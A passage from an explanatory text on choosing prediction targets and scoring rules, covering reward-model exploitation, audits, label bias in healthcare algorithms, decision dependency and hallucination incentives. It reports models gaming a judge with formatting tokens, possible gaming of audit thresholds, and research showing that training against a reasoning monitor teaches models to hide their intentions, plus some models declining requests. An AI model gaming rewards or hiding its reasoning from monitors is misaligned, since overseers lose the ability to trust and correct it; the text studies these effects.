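| Mathematics, scored by a model, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, scored by a model, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

In the last row, a small language model with access to the correct answers scored the solutions from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, far below its level at the start of training. In these experiments, models learned to raise their scores by adding extra brackets and formatting tags. The length of the gradient rose sharply as they began to exploit the judge, so developers could also use it as a warning sign.

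A KL penalty was much less useful when a fixed rule checked the final answer, and it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points. Some developers have therefore stopped using it for such tasks, including, according to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo. The Kimi team kept it to make training more stable. A wrong answer is unlikely to pass the rule's check, but training against the rule can still go wrong. Without a penalty, one model kept improving on the easiest fifth of a harder set of problems while its accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on the hardest fifth rose to 16.2%.

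The experiments used small models. In the chatbot test, the same model supplied the training preferences and judged the final answers, so there was no gap between what the labels measured and what the researchers wanted.

Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic weakness. A proxy can be flat but wrong, giving high reward across a broad region of bad answers. The penalty might then steer training towards that region, and the small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They didn't see this in their experiments and know of no proxy like it, but some of the failures described earlier might fit. A reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher raises its score gradually with every added sentence, and one that predicts thumbs-up may score flattery highly in almost any wording. A wrong target need not have a steep reward, though whether these rewards are flat would have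 to be measured.

### Auditing during training

Developers who have a trusted measure that is impractical to use on every answer can use it on some of them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training normally used the proxy score, but with probability p the program audited an answer, replacing its proxy score with the gold score. It also subtracted a penalty equal to F times the amount by which the proxy score exceeded the gold score plus a set tolerance.

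Economists who study crime have long asked whether certain punishment deters better than severe punishment. Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the probability p and size F of a fine while keeping p times F equal to 1, so the expected fine for a given answer stayed the same. Two judge models then compared the final answers with those of the starting model.

| Method | Share of answers audited | Fine F | Answers preferred to the starting model's |
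|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | none | none | 66.6% |
| Rare, severe audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Frequent, mild audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Length penalty, no audits | none | none | 60.4% |

Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones. Each tenfold increase in frequency raised the preference rate by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). One likely reason is that large, rare fines make training noisy. If the proxy overrates an answer by 0.5 beyond the tolerance, the expected fine is 0.5 in both cases, but its standard deviation is 3.5 with rare, severe audits and 1 with frequent, mild ones. When audits are rare, the few answers that are audited dominate each update.

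The comparison holds the expected fine constant but not the cost of auditing. Training generated about 307,000 answers, so auditing 2% required about 6,000 gold scores, while auditing 20% required about 61,000. A larger reward model can supply that many cheaply, but human experts couldn't.

Targeted audits checked an answer when the main proxy scored it much higher than a second proxy did. Wang and colleagues set the threshold to audit 5% of answers, but the share rose to 8.2% as the two proxies disagreed more during training. Per audit, targeting was no more effective than choosing at random. A model can also avoid targeted audits, unlike random ones, by keeping answers just below the threshold. There was a slight excess of answers there, which could be an early sign of metric gaming or due to chance.

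### Penalising what a model writes

The effect of a penalty also depends on what developers measure to decide when to apply it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes includes a plan to take a shortcut, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Penalising such plans may not stop the shortcuts.

Baker and colleagues (2025, cited in Wang and colleagues) found that training models against a monitor of their written reasoning teaches the models to hide their intentions.

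Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 0.7 on average, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 0.5. A model that takes the shortcut openly then gets 0.5, less than for honest work, but one that takes it silently still gets 1. Training will therefore favour taking the shortcut silently over doing honest work.

Developers who leave the model's reasoning unpenalised can read it to find shortcuts, then correct the task or reward that made those shortcuts score well. But once they train on the reasoning, it becomes another proxy, and they lose a source of evidence about what the model is doing.

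## How can an accurate prediction be of the wrong thing?

The limits in the last section keep a search away from a proxy's errors, but they don't help when the proxy perfectly predicts the wrong target variable.

Suppose the tutoring service codes an explanation as x = +1 if it gives the answer and x = −1 if it doesn't. Giving the answer raises star ratings, with a true slope of 1, but it also stops pupils from practising, so the slope for learning, on a similar scale, is −1. With a few ratings, the estimated slope might be 0 or 2, and with millions it settles at 1. That estimate is accurate for stars but wrong by 2 for learning. A ridge penalty can halve the slope or shrink it to 0.01, but it can't make it negative. Any positive slope ranks the drafts in the same order, so pupils see the ones that give the answer, whatever the penalty.

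In general, a flexible model trained on squared error approaches E[Y|X], the average label Y among cases with inputs X. If A is a measure of the aim, the error that remains after perfect training is

E[Y|X] − E[A|X]

This expression is the source of the target gap in the tutoring service's accounts, and it includes neither the number of training cases nor the strength of the penalty. A held-out test doesn't reveal the gap, because the test labels are star ratings too. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) points out that if the same process mislabels the training and test data, nobody can tell from those data when the model is wrong.

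### Errors, biases and wrong targets

A *recording error* is a slip unrelated to the case being judged, such as a pupil tapping the wrong star. Suppose such slips reverse 10% of all verdicts on whether an explanation is good. An explanation that 80% of pupils like then gets good verdicts from 74%, and one that 20% like gets them from 26%. The two explanations are still ranked correctly, and anyone who knows the rate of slips can calculate the true figures. More data helps because it makes the estimates of the 74% and the 26% more precise.

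With *label bias*, the label's error depends on the case. Passi and Barocas give the example of using arrests to measure crime. Suppose 10% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and the police arrest half of the offenders in one and a fifth in the other. The arrest rates are 5% and 2%, so a model trained on arrests rates the first neighbourhood as two and a half times as risky as the second. More arrest records make this wrong estimate more precise. Correcting it requires information from outside the data, such as a survey that asks people about crimes they have suffered.

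A *wrongly specified target*, such as star ratings used in place of learning, can have labels with no errors. The only remedy is to collect or choose different labels.

Which of these names fits can depend on what the engineers say they are predicting. Arrest records are biased labels for offences but good labels for arrests. If an engineer declares arrests to be the target, the labels no longer count as biased, but the predictions stay the same.

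### Costs in place of health needs

American hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results.

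The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically put patients who scored above the 97th percentile forward for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

The score predicted costs almost equally well for the two groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the programme was meant for ill people, and at the 97th percentile Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia than White patients with the same score.

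The two results fit together because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poorer people find it harder to get to appointments or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence of Black patients' lower trust in doctors and of bias among doctors. Less care means lower costs, so a model that predicts costs accurately has to underrate the needs of people who get less care.

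To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a fairer choice. They replaced the least ill White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used data on how ill people turned out to be, which no algorithm has in advance, so 46.5% shows the size of the disparity, not what a better algorithm would achieve.

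A separate experiment tested the effect of changing only the label. The researchers trained three models in the same way on different labels and examined the 3% of patients each model scored highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
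|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last, although the three models look similar by the usual measures. Each identifies patients with high costs and many illnesses, and an engineer could defend any of them.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined health and costs. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

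Doctors had corrected much less of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The new labels also have weaknesses. A count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so it can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. This is the same kind of bias as before, though presumably smaller.

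### When past decisions change the labels

A label can also mislead when somebody has already acted on the risk the model is supposed to predict. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which pneumonia patients are most likely to die, so it can give them intensive care. Patients who also have asthma would face a 20% risk of death in an ordinary ward. The hospital's doctors know this and have always sent them to intensive care, where 5% of them die. Other patients have gone to the ordinary ward, where 10% die.

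A model trained on these records predicts 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for the rest. Both figures are correct, and the model would do well on any held-out sample of the same records. But it ranks the patients with asthma last for intensive care.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients of each kind and 1,000 intensive-care places, and intensive care would cut the other patients' risk by three quarters as well, to 2.5%. Under the doctors' rule, 50 patients with asthma and 100 others die. If the hospital follows the model, 200 patients with asthma and 25 others die, 75 more deaths in total.

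Zhang and Coston (2026) call this problem *decision dependency* in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* They cite Caruana and colleagues (2015), who found that asthma appeared to lower the risk of death in real pneumonia records. Zhang and Coston also give figures from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports about children to investigate. Staff investigated about half, and 25% of all the children were the subject of a new report within six months. The estimated rate would have been 30% with no investigations and 20% if staff had investigated everybody. A model trained on the recorded outcomes will therefore underestimate the risk for the children whom an investigation helps most.

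This distortion comes from decisions made before anyone trained the model. A new model can also change later outcomes, a different problem covered in the section on predictions that change what they predict.

### Estimating what would have happened

To state what the hospital wants, we need a symbol for an outcome that may never have happened. Let X be what the hospital knows about a patient at admission. Let T be 1 if the patient got intensive care and 0 if not, and let Y be the recorded outcome, with 1 for death. Then let Y(0) be the outcome the patient would have had without intensive care, and Y(1) the outcome with it. The hospital wants

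E[Y(0)|X]

which is the risk without intensive care for patients like this one. An ordinary model learns E[Y|X] instead. If p₀ is the share of such patients who didn't get intensive care, then

E[Y|X] = p₀ · E[Y|X, T=0] + (1 − p₀) · E[Y|X, T=1]

Suppose the hospital had given intensive care to 80% of patients with asthma, picked at random. Their recorded risk would be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5%, or 8%. They would still rank below the other patients, whose risk was 10%.

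The remedy is to train only on the untreated patients. Two steps show why this works:

E[Y(0)|X] = E[Y(0)|X, T=0] = E[Y|X, T=0]

The first step relies on *conditional ignorability*, the assumption that among patients with the same X, the decision to treat was unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. The untreated patients are then typical of all patients with that X. The second step relies on *consistency*, the assumption that an untreated patient's recorded outcome is the outcome without treatment. In the example, the untreated fifth of the patients with asthma die at a rate of 20%, the figure the hospital needs.

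Another method gives each untreated patient a weight of 1/p₀ and each treated patient a weight of zero. With 1,000 asthma patients, of whom 200 were untreated and 40 of those died, each untreated patient counts five times. The weighted deaths come to 200 out of 1,000, again 20%. In general, if w is the weight, its average for any given X is p₀ · (1/p₀) = 1. Under conditional ignorability the weight is unrelated to Y(0), so

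E[wY|X] = E[w|X] · E[Y(0)|X] = E[Y(0)|X]

Weighting helps when one simple model has to cover many kinds of patient, because it gives the untreated patients the same mix of X as the whole population.

Both methods need *overlap*, meaning that some patients with each relevant X went untreated. The original example lacks overlap because the hospital treated every patient with asthma. For those patients, p₀ is zero and the weight would be one divided by zero. A model trained on the untreated patients would have no examples of asthma. It might give patients with asthma the same 10% as everyone else, but no data would support that prediction. The hospital needs other evidence, such as records from a hospital with a different rule, or it can keep the doctors' rule and use the model only for patients without asthma.

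Conditional ignorability can fail even when there are plenty of untreated cases. Suppose half of the asthma patients have severe asthma and would face a 30% risk of death in the ordinary ward, while the other half have mild asthma and would face a 10% risk. The doctors can see who is severe, but the records list only "asthma". If the doctors treat just the severe cases, 10% of the untreated patients die, and the method estimates a 10% risk for all asthma patients when the true average is 20%. No one could detect this error from the records. Zhang and Coston also assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which would be false for a vaccine.

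Even a correct estimate of untreated risk, E[Y(0)|X], may be the wrong thing to rank patients by. A very frail patient might have a 40% risk in the ordinary ward and 38% in intensive care. Ranking by untreated risk would put this patient ahead of the patient with asthma, even though treatment lowers the frail patient's risk by only 2 points and the other's by 15. Hospitals that pick the neediest patients for care management assume that these patients also benefit most, as Obermeyer and colleagues note. To rank by benefit, a hospital would also have to estimate treated risk, E[Y(1)|X], from treated patients, under matching assumptions.

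### A test of language models

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write their prediction code, and the model may then choose the target. People tend to accept its choices. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would detect decision dependency. Each prompt contained a description of a dataset, ten example rows and a request for code to train a predictive model. The tasks were to predict new reports to a child-welfare hotline, patients' healthcare costs and jobseekers' earnings. Some people in each dataset had already received an intervention, which was an investigation, a place in a care programme or job training, depending on the task, and the right target was the outcome without that intervention.

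The researchers varied how much help the request included, and collected 9,240 responses. They tested the six older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in August 2026, and the five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in September. Another language model judged whether the code estimated the right target. It agreed with one of the researchers on 104 of 105 sampled responses from the newer models. The table shows how often the code was right.

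| Setting | Models | No guidance | Situation described in plain words | Target, assumption and method given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | older | 0% | 51% | 99% |
| Child welfare | newer | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Healthcare | older | 0% | 57% | 100% |
| Healthcare | newer | 2% | 99% | 100% |
| Employment | older | 20% | 51% | 99% |
| Employment | newer | 78% | 99% | 100% |

The newer models can solve the problem, since a plain description was enough for them, but that description was a strong hint. It mentioned that an investigation might protect children and so change their outcomes, which is most of what an analyst has to notice. Without the description, the request was for a model of the recorded outcome, so a language model that predicted the recorded outcome was following instructions. An analyst who overlooks decision dependency will write that kind of request.

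The employment data come from a job-training study famous among researchers who study cause and effect. Zhang and Coston suspect the models did better there because they had seen such data handled correctly. Results also varied between models of the same generation. On the child-welfare task without guidance, Claude Opus 5.5 got the target right in 24 of 30 responses, Claude Fable 5.1 in 7, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

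Many responses described the problem but left it in the code. Among the newer models without guidance, 57% of child-welfare responses and 40% of healthcare responses did this. Most of these child-welfare responses warned that the code didn't estimate what would happen without an investigation. False assurances were rarer. When the older models had a plain description, about 8% of their responses claimed to estimate the right target but had a faulty procedure or misdescribed it. For the newer models, the figure was 0.15%.

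A model can follow the right procedure without identifying the conditions under which it works. When the request told the models to train on untreated cases, nearly all of them did so, but only 2% of the older models' correct responses and 21% of the newer models' named any assumption behind the method. In the healthcare task, even a perfect response predicted costs, with all the problems that Obermeyer and colleagues had found.

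### How practitioners choose a target

During six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, Passi and Barocas found that the choice of a target did not follow the textbook order, in which it comes before the data. One project was for CarCorp, their name for a company that sells car dealers the details of people with poor credit who want a loan. A manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads.

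The staff first agreed that a good lead was one that a particular dealer would finance. But few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which strongly affect those decisions. The company had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and these were in overlapping ranges, such as 476–525 and 451–500. An analyst then pointed out that dealers rarely finance anyone below 500. The task became predicting whether a person's score was above 500.

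The available data shaped each of these steps, and each was reasonable given the one before, but the errors they introduce accumulate. If lead quality, dealer financing, dealers' recorded decisions and credit scores each had a correlation of 0.8 with the next, and the errors were unrelated, credit scores would have a correlation of 0.8³, or 0.51, with lead quality. CarCorp's model did little better than a coin flip on people near the threshold, and the company halted the project. An analyst later explained the failure in terms of the difficulty of telling low credit scores apart, and no longer in terms of lead quality.

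Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found similar improvisation when they interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare for *Measurement as Bricolage*. The interviewees wanted a target that was valid, simple, predictable, cheap and easy to transfer to other institutions, but they compromised on validity to keep it predictable. One dropped any project whose model had less than a 70% chance of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one. Nobody had a comparable cut-off for validity, which is harder to quantify.

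Researchers can be tempted to change the target until the model does well. One interviewee wanted to predict complications of diabetes, found that heart disease was hard to predict and switched to kidney disease. The inputs included measurements closely related to the definition of kidney disease, so part of the improvement may have come from predicting information already in the inputs. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about it in a clinic.

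Improvisation can also improve a target. A data scientist who worked on animal health wrote a rule for finding pets with a disease in veterinary records, asked a vet which cases it got wrong, and revised it 20 to 30 times. Another data scientist's team had reading tests from only a few schools, so it predicted reading ability from pupils' work on an early lesson, checked the predictions against the tests it had, and then used the predictions for everyone else.

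One interviewee abandoned a model for coeliac disease that had good accuracy, because only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had test results and the clinic wanted to screen everybody. Ordinary performance figures would not have shown this flaw. We can't estimate from the interviews how often such flaws go unnoticed, since the 15 participants came from the researchers' own professional networks and chose which projects to talk about.

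### Several defensible targets

Often no single target is clearly right, and the choice of target then decides who gets help. Suppose patient A's predicted costs are 1.5 standard deviations above average and predicted illness is 0.5 above. For patient B, the figures are 0.5 and 1.2. If a hospital gives costs a weight of v and illness a weight of 1 − v, A scores 0.5 + v and B scores 1.2 − 0.7v. A gets the last available place if v is above about 0.41, and B gets it if v is lower. None of these predictions is in doubt, so better data wouldn't settle who should have the place.

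*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) measured how many patients' selection depends on how the prediction target is defined. It used a synthetic version of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues and combined total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions with every possible set of weights. Selection depended on the weights for nearly 5% of all patients. When the top 10% got places, more than half of those selected kept their places whatever the weights were.

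For comparison, they fixed one target and varied the model, allowing any model that predicted the target almost as well as the best one. Only 1% to 2% of the selected patients could lose their places because of a change of model. The 5% is a share of all patients, not just those selected, so dividing one figure by the other would be misleading. Still, the choice of target clearly mattered more than the choice among good models.

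A hospital can therefore be confident about the patients whom every reasonable target selects. For the others, it must be able to justify its weights to a patient who missed out. Watson-Daniels and colleagues also searched for the weights that selected the most Black patients, which were 5% on total costs and 95% on chronic conditions. The resulting group still accounted for a large share of costs and illness. But the search maximised the share of Black patients rather than equal treatment at equal need, so a hospital would have to defend that aim as well.

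### Steps for defining a task

These findings suggest a procedure for turning an aim into a prediction problem:

1. Describe the decision and what happens to a person under each option. Hotline staff either investigate a report or close it, so they need to know what would happen if they closed it.
2. Write down the wanted quantity before looking at which data exist. Include the population, the outcome, the period and the decision, as in "the chance that a patient admitted with pneumonia dies within 30 days in an ordinary ward".
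3. For each possible label, list what else could change it. One of the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed noted that time spent in an emergency department depends on staffing and crowding as well as on illness.
4. Measure the aim more directly on a small sample, and compare groups of people who have the same predicted score. This is how Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias. If the tutoring service tested 200 pupils, the share who solved a fresh problem would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is small enough to reveal an 18-point target gap.
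5. Find out which past decisions affected the labels, choose the training cases accordingly, and count the untreated cases of each kind. Where there are none, look for other evidence.
6. Train a model on each defensible label and compare whom the models select.
7. Set a minimum standard for validity as well as accuracy, and decide in advance what result would end the project.

Zhang and Coston recommend giving a language model the same information: the outcome, the past decision, the inputs available before that decision, the cases to train on and the assumptions that justify using them. The analyst should then read the code to see which records and columns it uses, because the accompanying explanation may be wrong. They haven't yet tested these guidelines in real workplaces.

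The fourth step can be a burden. An interviewee who worked on mathematics software didn't want to test pupils more often, because tests take time away from lessons. Using a small sample reduces this burden, and a rough check is easier to justify for a tutoring tool than for university admissions.

### Should some decisions rest on prediction at all?

The steps above assume that some version of the prediction is worth making. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They define *predictive optimisation* as using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and making decisions about them based on those predictions. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant awaiting trial will re-offend.

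Wang, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents, and argue that the same flaws recur across predictive optimisation systems. Two are familiar from this section: the label differs from what people care about, and a good prediction of an outcome doesn't show which decision would improve it. The others are that individual lives are hard to predict by any method, and that people often have no effective way to contest a decision. In their view, these flaws are hard to fix by technical means and cancel the promised gains in accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They therefore want such a system treated as illegitimate by default unless its developer can show how it avoids the flaws. In the journal version, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) restate the thesis as a claim that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms".

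Obermeyer and colleagues give the most direct reply, though they wrote earlier. They conclude that label biases "are fixable", and the 84% reduction is good evidence for this. They also show that relying more on human judgement isn't automatically better, since doctors had corrected little of the bias. A hospital with too few places has to choose patients somehow, so critics of a predictive system need to compare it with the method that would replace it.

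This reply is stronger for care programmes than for courts. Suppose 60% of the people a tool flags would have the outcome it predicts. In a care programme, the other 40% get a nurse whom somebody else needed more. In a court that detains everyone the tool flags, the other 40% go to jail although they would not have re-offended. Courts also have worse data. Detention prevents most re-offending, so if judges always detain a certain kind of defendant, the records don't show what those defendants would have done if released, and a new label wouldn't supply that information.

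Zhang and Coston accept part of the objection. They say a valid target is a necessary early step but doesn't by itself justify using a system, especially in child welfare, where surveillance and institutional power over families are also at stake. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the language models they tested, declined 43 of 420 child-welfare requests because of concerns about ranking individual children and families.

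Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan later joined Liu, Raji and others in arguing that researchers should study such a system as an intervention, following its predictions through to people's decisions and the outcomes (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). For example, a county could introduce a screening tool in a randomly chosen half of its offices and compare what happens to the children in the two groups. A trial like this could show that a tool helps even though its target is imperfect, or that an accurate tool changes nothing. But it would expose families to the tool before anyone knew whether it worked, and Wang, Kapoor and colleagues want developers to justify a system before using it on people.

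## Which score makes a predictor honest and useful?

Suppose the tutoring service has settled on a good target, whether a pupil solves a new problem a week after reading an explanation. It wants a model to state the chance of this and needs a formula to score the forecasts. Some formulas give the best score to a model that states the true chance, while others reward exaggeration.

### Proper scoring rules

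Let p be the true chance that a pupil succeeds and q the chance that the model states. The outcome y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The simplest score is the absolute error |q − y|, where lower is better. Its average is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the expected absolute error keeps falling as the forecast probability rises, so the forecast with the lowest expected error is 100%. A model trained on absolute error therefore learns to make forecasts that are too extreme.

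The *Brier score* squares the error, which changes the average to

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when q = p. The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. The slope of its average is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when it is above, so the best forecast is again p. Any other forecast raises the average score by exactly the KL divergence between the true and the stated chances.

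Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast gives a worse expected score. Higher scores are better in their paper, but most recent work treats lower scores as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

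The table gives average scores when the true chance is 70%. Accuracy is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%.

| Stated chance | Accuracy | Absolute error | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.246 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.42 | 0.210 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.294 | 1.39 |

Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, since it can't distinguish 51% from 99%. Absolute error prefers the overconfident forecast. The Brier and logarithmic scores both prefer 70%, but the logarithmic score punishes overconfidence much more, and its penalty is infinite if something happens that the model called impossible. (All this assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, an assumption that the next section drops.)

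### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among all the cases given a 70% chance, about 70% turn out positive, and likewise for every other percentage. Suppose half of the service's pupils have a 90% chance of success and the other half a 10% chance. One model predicts 50% for everybody, and another predicts 90% for the first half and 10% for the second. Both are calibrated, but only the second model can help a teacher decide who needs attention.

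The Brier score distinguishes the two models. For each group its average is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where p is now the share of pupils in the group who succeed. Calibration makes the first term zero, so the models differ only in the second, which is 0.25 for the model that puts everybody in one group and 0.09 for the model that separates the groups.

A calibration score can also fail to reflect how good a model's answers are. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a model could get a calibration error of zero by answering every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0%. A model that answered every question correctly with 0% confidence would get the worst possible calibration error.

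### Why language models make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*, and Kalai and colleagues trace them to the scores used at two stages of development.

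In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text using the logarithmic score. Kalai and colleagues show that this leads to errors even if the training text contains none. Take a set of plausible statements, |V| of them true and |E| false. Turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then test the classifier on an even mix of true statements from the training distribution and false ones picked at random. The result is

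share of false statements in the model's output ≥ 2 · (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The 2 arises because a false statement the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test but more than 1/|E| of the model's output. The term δ measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements with their share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could improve its logarithmic score just by rescaling those probabilities.

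No classifier can tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones for a birthday the training text never mentions. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how often the next fact will be new. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The logarithmic score works as intended here. It rewards a model for matching the distribution of text, in which people state many facts that the model cannot know. A system that looked answers up in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would avoid these errors but would model text poorly.

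Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a chance p of being right then earns p on average, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing earns p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the evaluator should set

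L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the 3 as 2.) With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points on average, and one that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2.

A single threshold reveals only whether a model's confidence is above t. An evaluator can learn more by using many. Suppose "I don't know" earns t points and a wrong answer earns 0, which creates the same incentive as the penalty, and the evaluator averages the results over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A model that answers whenever its confidence q is above t then gets

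1 − (1 − q)²/2 for a right answer, and ½ − q²/2 for a wrong one

The expected score, pq + (1 − q²)/2, is highest only at q = p, so the score is strictly proper. It subtracts half the Brier score and gives an extra half point for being right, so unlike calibration error, it rewards knowledge as well as calibration.

### The evidence on guessing

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

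The 2026 paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The score in the fifth column is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with a penalty of 1 | Right when told to always guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | 20.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | 21.8% |

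o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. The last column suggests that GPT-5-mini could answer at least as many questions correctly, and that its accuracy is lower only because it declines to answer more often.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers, and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. This lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the remedy raised the score by 7 to 23 points.

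They then stated the scoring rule in each question, an approach they call an *open rubric*. The remedy now improved the score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, the remedy worked differently, because the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined. Stating the rule also helped without the remedy. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by declining every question.

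These experiments show that the model that guesses more can score higher on accuracy, but not how much of the guessing comes from developers' pursuit of accuracy, because the models' training stayed the same. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 analysis names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but doesn't separate them empirically. OpenAI's public summary, *why language models hallucinate*, makes the weaker claim that evaluations encourage guessing and do not directly cause hallucinations.

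### Objections to changing the score

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that the cause is the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer has to produce some continuation of the text, and in their view it has no internal record of what it does and doesn't know, so new scores could change its style but couldn't teach it when to decline. They report that an external program prevented all false answers in their tests by checking claims against a structured store of facts and blocking any it couldn't verify.

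The first step of this argument is weak, because "I don't know" is also a continuation of the text, and GPT-5-mini produced something like it for 63% of the SimpleQA questions. The claim about self-knowledge also seems too strong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The external checker shows that checking works where somebody has already collected the facts, but it doesn't rule out other methods. Still, the negative scores at high penalties show that models' knowledge of their own limits is far from good enough, and a better scoring rule can't supply that knowledge directly.

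A model can also decline too often, and an evaluator who counted only hallucinations would give the best score to a model that never answered. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both answered 38.8% of its questions correctly, but Llama made things up in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined more often. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini, however, each declined about half of the questions, which limits their usefulness.

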